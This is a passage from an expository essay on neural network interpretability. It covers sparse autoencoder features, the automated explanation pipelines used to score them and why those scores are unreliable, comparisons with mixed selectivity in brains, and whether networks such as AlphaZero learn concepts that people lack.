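Since judging these units by eye is subjective, they also measured learning speed. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. Such models quickly memorise their training problems but often take far longer to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the model typically needed 98,000 steps to solve 99% of the problems it hadn't seen. The table gives the median number of steps with the extra loss.

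| What the autoencoder compresses | Learns only from what it rebuilds best | Learns from everything | Never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each MLP unit, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| Each attention connection, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 run in 8 succeeded |
| A layer's MLP units, on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention, on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

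The selective version was fastest in every row, up to 12 times faster than weight decay alone. But when whole layers were compressed, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the time by more than half. So some of the benefit comes from compressing activations into fewer dimensions, whether or not the autoencoder has learned anything about regularity. The problem also has an unusually regular solution, and Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large language models.

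### Brains also mix features

Khosla and colleagues found that brains and trained networks both consistently favour certain axes, so the contrast between tidy brains and messy networks is too simple. They compared the tuning of individual brain responses and network units in vision and hearing, using methods that are sensitive to the choice of axes. The axes of networks trained on natural images or sounds partly matched those of sensory cortex. Gradient descent and evolution had therefore reached some of the same axes, even though the networks were not penalised for energy use or wiring. Khosla and colleagues also argue that such axes can reduce the wiring needed by later areas and help a system generalise, so the axes may arise for several reasons.

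Outside the sensory areas, neurons are often much harder to label. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task. Each aspect could still be read from the population even after the researchers removed individual cells' selectivity for it.

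This nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout compute more things. Suppose one neuron represents $a$ and another $b$, each either +1 or −1, and a later cell must detect whether $a$ and $b$ match. No weighted sum of the two neurons can do this, but adding a third neuron that responds to the product $ab$ solves the problem. In the monkeys, the activity occupied fewer dimensions on trials where they made mistakes, which suggests that the extra dimensions helped them do the task.

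Mixed selectivity and superposition both make single neurons hard to interpret, but they are different. A neuron that responds to the product of two features adds a dimension to the population's activity, while superposition represents more features than the activity has dimensions. To establish superposition in a brain area, researchers would have to show that the area represents more features than its activity has dimensions, and nobody has a complete list of the features that any large brain area represents. Mixed responses therefore show that evolution hasn't given every neuron one simple meaning, but they don't by themselves show that brains use superposition.

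Uri Hasson and colleagues go further and argue that brains and artificial networks are the same kind of optimiser. In a passage from their 2020 paper quoted by Elber-Dorozko, they write that both "blindly fit the task-relevant structure of the world" without trying to discover the process that generated it. On this direct-fit view, a brain should contain many overlapping solutions that work well where the animal has experience, rather than a neat set of underlying variables. Its features might then look as fractured as a trained network's if anyone could inspect them as completely as the skull network's.

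Artificial networks predict brain activity surprisingly well. Elber-Dorozko describes a study by Yamins and colleagues (2014) in which a network trained only to classify objects predicted about 48% of the variance in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys, twice as much as other models. But the prediction used weighted combinations of many network units, so it provides little evidence about whether individual units match individual neurons.

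Elber-Dorozko objects that similar activity does not show that two systems developed in similar ways or work in the same way. Someone who had never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and build a radiator to explain how it does so. Both heat up when connected to electricity, but the radiator would not explain why the bulb has a thin filament, which is there to produce light. A network trained to play chess could be just as misleading about how people play, because people use brains that evolved for other things. The direct-fit view is more plausible for capacities such as recognising objects, which both evolution and learning would tend to improve.

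### What evolution itself contributes

Most of the differences seem to come from constraints that evolved systems happen to face. In the experiments on wiring penalties and changing goals, all the networks evolved, but those with unpenalized connections or a constant goal were less modular, so evolution alone was not enough to produce the same modularity. Evolution isn't necessary either, because gradient descent can include similar constraints, such as a penalty on activity or a reward for regular units. The energy argument doesn't depend on evolution and applies to any system in which activity is penalized and can't be negative.

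Other features of evolution are harder to separate from the process itself. Evolution can only modify organisms that already work, so early solutions become the foundation for later ones, as symmetry did for the Picbreeder skull. It can also favour lineages whose mutations tend to be useful, whereas ordinary gradient descent lowers the error of the current network without comparing how well altered copies of different networks perform. If evolution itself makes individual weights meaningful, this selection for useful mutations is the most likely reason. But the skull may exaggerate how understandable evolved systems are, because Picbreeder's visitors selected offspring that looked interesting to people, while natural environments favour offspring that survive.

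A better experiment would use the same starting network, sequence of targets and activity penalties for both methods, and change only whether the weights evolve or are trained by gradient descent. If the resulting networks still differed, the search method would be responsible. If they didn't, developers could get whatever benefits evolution offers by changing the training conditions.

Neither outcome would make the resulting features canonical in the strong sense. If the order in which a system learns things affects how it represents them, two systems can face the same world and perform the same task but still have different features. Each network's features could still be independent of the analyst, but researchers would have to find them separately in each network or show that its training had enough in common with that of a network they already understood.

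## Whether people can understand the features

A network could have exactly one correct dictionary, and people might still not understand its entries. A latent can also be easy to understand but fail to appear when training is repeated with a different random seed, as happened with one for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations.

Researchers disagree about what understanding a feature requires. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if the person can't put the difference into words. Most studies instead test whether a short written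 explanation helps a reader predict when the latent will be active.

### From examples to a score

An SAE can have millions of latents, so language models do most of the labelling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the network on 10 million tokens and recorded where each latent was active. They then showed a language model 40 short passages that activated the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for an explanation. One latent was active on words such as "return", "circle back" and "retreat". The language model's explanation was prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

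Another language model then acts as a judge. It receives the explanation and some new passages, and does one of three tasks:

- In simulation, it estimates the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true activations.
- In detection, it decides whether each passage activates the latent at all.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

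A common score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of positive examples accepted} + \text{share of negative examples rejected}),$$

which is 0.5 for guessing. Median scores of about 0.75 are typical. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for example, reports 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Both tasks are much cheaper than simulation, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.61 between their combined score and the simulation score.

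Latents can also be tested without explanations. Paulo and Belrose acted as judges themselves. They looked at four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and tried to pick the one that doesn't. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the latent's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. This is good evidence that many latents make sense to people, although the test covered only 56 latents from a very small language model, and the judges were interpretability researchers.

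### Explanations that fit only some activations

The explanation of a latent depends on which passages the explaining model is given. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that explanations based on the strongest activations tend to be precise but miss the rest of what the latent responds to. Sampling evenly from strong and weak activations can produce explanations too broad to be useful.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of inaccurate descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. The site described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description didn't activate it at all. It was better described as responding to code in the programming language Dart. The site described another as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

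An explanation of a feature can also reflect the subject of a single document. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a latent that seemed to be about violence, death and controversial events when all the examples came from the same context. When the examples came from different contexts, the explanation became "a specific, named concept or entity within a broader category", which could apply to almost anything.

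Even if an explanation fits every passage that activates a latent, the latent may fail to activate on other passages that fit it equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a latent's examples and measured the latent's sensitivity, meaning how often it activated on them. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor texts did not explain these failures, since human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples. Feature absorption would produce such failures. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

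These figures also come from a favourable selection. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, and kept only the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded to shortened versions of their own examples. The filter was reasonable, because without it a failure could have come from the shortening, but it means we know little about the other four-fifths.

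### Why a good score can hide poor predictions

A detection test might contain 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 that don't. In practice, nearly every latent is inactive on nearly every token, so even a low false-alarm rate matters a great deal.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. A judge given explanations of the latents correctly rejected about 80% of inactive cases. Suppose it also recognises 72% of active ones (a balanced accuracy of 0.76). On a typical token, it would correctly identify about 23 active latents and wrongly select more than 6,500 inactive ones, so only about one in 285 of its positive answers would be right. Even if it rejected 99% of inactive cases, it would wrongly select over 300 latents per token.

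To see how much this matters, they replaced the real activations in one layer of a small language model with activations that another model predicted from the explanations. They adjusted the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be. The language model still performed about as badly as when they set the layer's whole output to zero.

This is a much harder test than picking out the odd passage, and a better match for the strong feature hypothesis. But the predicting model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better with the same explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that the latents can't be adequately described in words.

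### How much scores depend on the test

A judge can sometimes get a high score without reading the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for a GPT-2 SAE. Passages that didn't activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for passages that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the explanations. A version of the rule without that extra information still beat the language models on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844, but the comparison was inconclusive for a small sample from Gemma.

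This doesn't show that the judges were using the shortcut. When Chen removed it, the average score of the one judge tested stayed about the same. In a simulation test without such cues, another judge's estimates correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the right explanation, and at 0.013 when it was given one for a different latent. So the explanations contain real information, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is not impressive on a test where counting gets 0.97.

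Scores for individual latents are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within each latent}}.$$

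A value near 1 means each latent keeps its score, and a value near 0 means the score gives almost no information about which latent it belongs to. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell lists the result for Pythia-160M, then Apertus-8B.

| What changes | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.16 |
| Random choice of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
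| Model that writes the explanation | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Most scores were unreliable even across different draws of examples from the same texts. For detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. A latent may therefore look exceptionally clear only because of which examples were drawn.

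Reliability can also be low because the latents are similarly interpretable, which leaves little variance between them. Testing each latent more seems to help. In the odd-one-out task, Paulo and Belrose asked the language models 100 questions about each latent, and the best model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. Average scores were fairly stable in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, so low reliability is worst for claims about particular latents.

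### Sensible latents from random networks

Latents can score as interpretable even when the network has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't by itself show that an SAE has found what a network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the latents had fuzzing scores similar to those from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models and narrowed as model size increased. Scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word received new random numbers as its input.

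That last result suggests that this happens because a random network still gives the same word a similar activation vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word. Heap and colleagues found latents for "trainers", "papers" and "tasks" in random networks. A judge can easily predict when such a latent is active, but the latent reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

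To tell the two cases apart, they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads across different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

The entropy of the tokens a latent responds to is 0 bits if it responds only to "papers" and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained networks, this entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good explanations. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Entropy doesn't directly measure abstraction, but it showed a difference between trained and random networks that the interpretability scores missed. Agreement between seeds also shows this difference, since almost none of the latents from a random GPT-2 were stable across seeds.

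In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they required each decoder direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The latents had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

These directions are less random than that sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was also trained without this limit. Latents in two such SAEs could start in unrelated directions, turn towards the same feature, and end up with a similarity to each other of only 0.36, well below the usual threshold for a match. The result is therefore better evidence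 that many different dictionaries look sensible.

Fixing the encoder at random values did much more damage, but about 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, that would be about 22,000 with reasonable explanations. Even such an SAE could supply many convincing examples, so a selection of clear latents is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

### Features that people don't use

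Some features are hard to explain because people have no concept that matches them. The best-known evidence is adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs imperceptibly so that a classifier gave the wrong label, and then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, nearly every training label would look like a mistake, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict what is in a photograph, which suggests that the first classifier's response to them was not a fault.

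Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do. The experiment supports the first claim but doesn't show that people couldn't understand the patterns. Some may be fine textures, such as the typical texture of a sweater, which people could learn about but don't need to rely on.

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) worries about networks that succeed because they have found a real regularity that no scientist has a concept for. This is the reverse of a "Clever Hans" network, which succeeds by exploiting irrelevant cues and is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to people's body language. AlphaFold2 may be an example of the case that worries Boge. In a 2020 competition, it predicted two-thirds of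 the test proteins' structures to within experimental accuracy, but biologists didn't learn directly from this how a protein's sequence determines its structure.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a concept that a network discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself. They showed four top grandmasters example positions illustrating the concepts, and all four got better at solving positions of this kind.

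The study is encouraging because it starts from the network's concepts instead of checking for ones that people already have. However, four players are a small sample, and as grandmasters they already know a great deal about chess. Their better moves also don't prove that they grasped the same concept as AlphaZero, since they might have learned a simpler rule that gives the same moves in these positions.

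Been Kim, one of the researchers on the chess study, argued in a 2025 position paper with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos that people need new words for machine concepts. They wanted each word to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made the answers more varied.

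Both of these words conveyed human ideas to a machine. Conveying machine ideas to people is harder, and a new word does this only if people can learn when it applies. The number of words is also a problem, since an educated adult knows some tens of thousands and the SAE that Tian and colleagues studied has about a million latents. People could still learn words for the few latents that matter most to a particular investigation.

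### Why a concept may be hard to understand

A concept may be unfamiliar only because nobody has learned it yet. Freiesleben points out that "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, although children learn it now. AlphaZero's chess concepts seem to be unfamiliar for the same reason, and people may be able to learn them through examples and practice.

Other concepts may be too complex to hold in mind. Suppose a latent's activity depends on 20 yes-or-no properties of a text in a way that no simple rule describes. A full description would be a table with $2^{20}$ rows, or just over a million. People could look up any row, and a computer could check the table against the latent, but nobody would understand the latent the way they understand "French". Dividing the table into smaller parts would help only if the network's computation had such parts.

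Even a simple concept can be hard to understand if it belongs to an activity that people don't share. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses the example of a pawn. Pawns can be made of any material and have almost any shape, so somebody who had never heard of chess would have no reason to group them together. Freiesleben suggests that people 100,000 years ago had rich concepts about hunting that we no longer understand. Explaining such a concept requires explaining its purpose, which a list of activating examples might not reveal.

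A low interpretability score doesn't show which of these cases applies, or whether the explanation is simply poor. The explanation may also describe what activates a latent when the latent's effect is easier to understand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a latent with no simple pattern in the texts that activate it, but activating it makes the model produce words about reputation.

### Whether more capable models will think in unfamiliar concepts

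*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that models' theoretical concepts are likely to become less like ours as the models improve, because better theories tend to replace old concepts with less familiar ones. Physicists today, for example, use concepts that the ancient Greeks lacked. The essay also argues that capable systems will probably invent concepts for new activities, as people did for chess. It predicts little change in concepts of everyday objects, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog, for instance, than by the features people already use. Our concept of a dog is much the same as the ancient Greeks' was.

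Language models may instead stay close to human concepts, because they learn from human text and learning a language may involve learning many of its concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, if it is right, is another reason to expect this.

AlphaZero provides evidence that networks can learn both human concepts and unfamiliar ones. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* quotes a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found that a broad range of human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero's network as it trains. AlphaZero never saw human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from people. But the study searched only for concepts people already had, so it could not have found any others. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts and found some. A more capable model could therefore keep the human concepts and add new ones. People might then understand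 most of its features, but not the ones that set it apart from weaker models.

Rising interpretability scores would not by themselves show that language models are staying close to human concepts. Heap and colleagues found that scores increased with model size, up to 6.9 billion parameters, in both trained networks and networks with random weights. The judges are also language models, so if models come to share concepts that people lack, one model could write an explanation that another uses successfully but no person can follow. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat human judgement as the standard and trust a model's scores only as far as they agree with it. In their tests, people usually found latents easier to interpret than the models did, which gave no sign that the models relied on patterns people couldn't see. That comparison used models from 2024 and early 2025, and researchers would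 need to repeat it as the judges improve.
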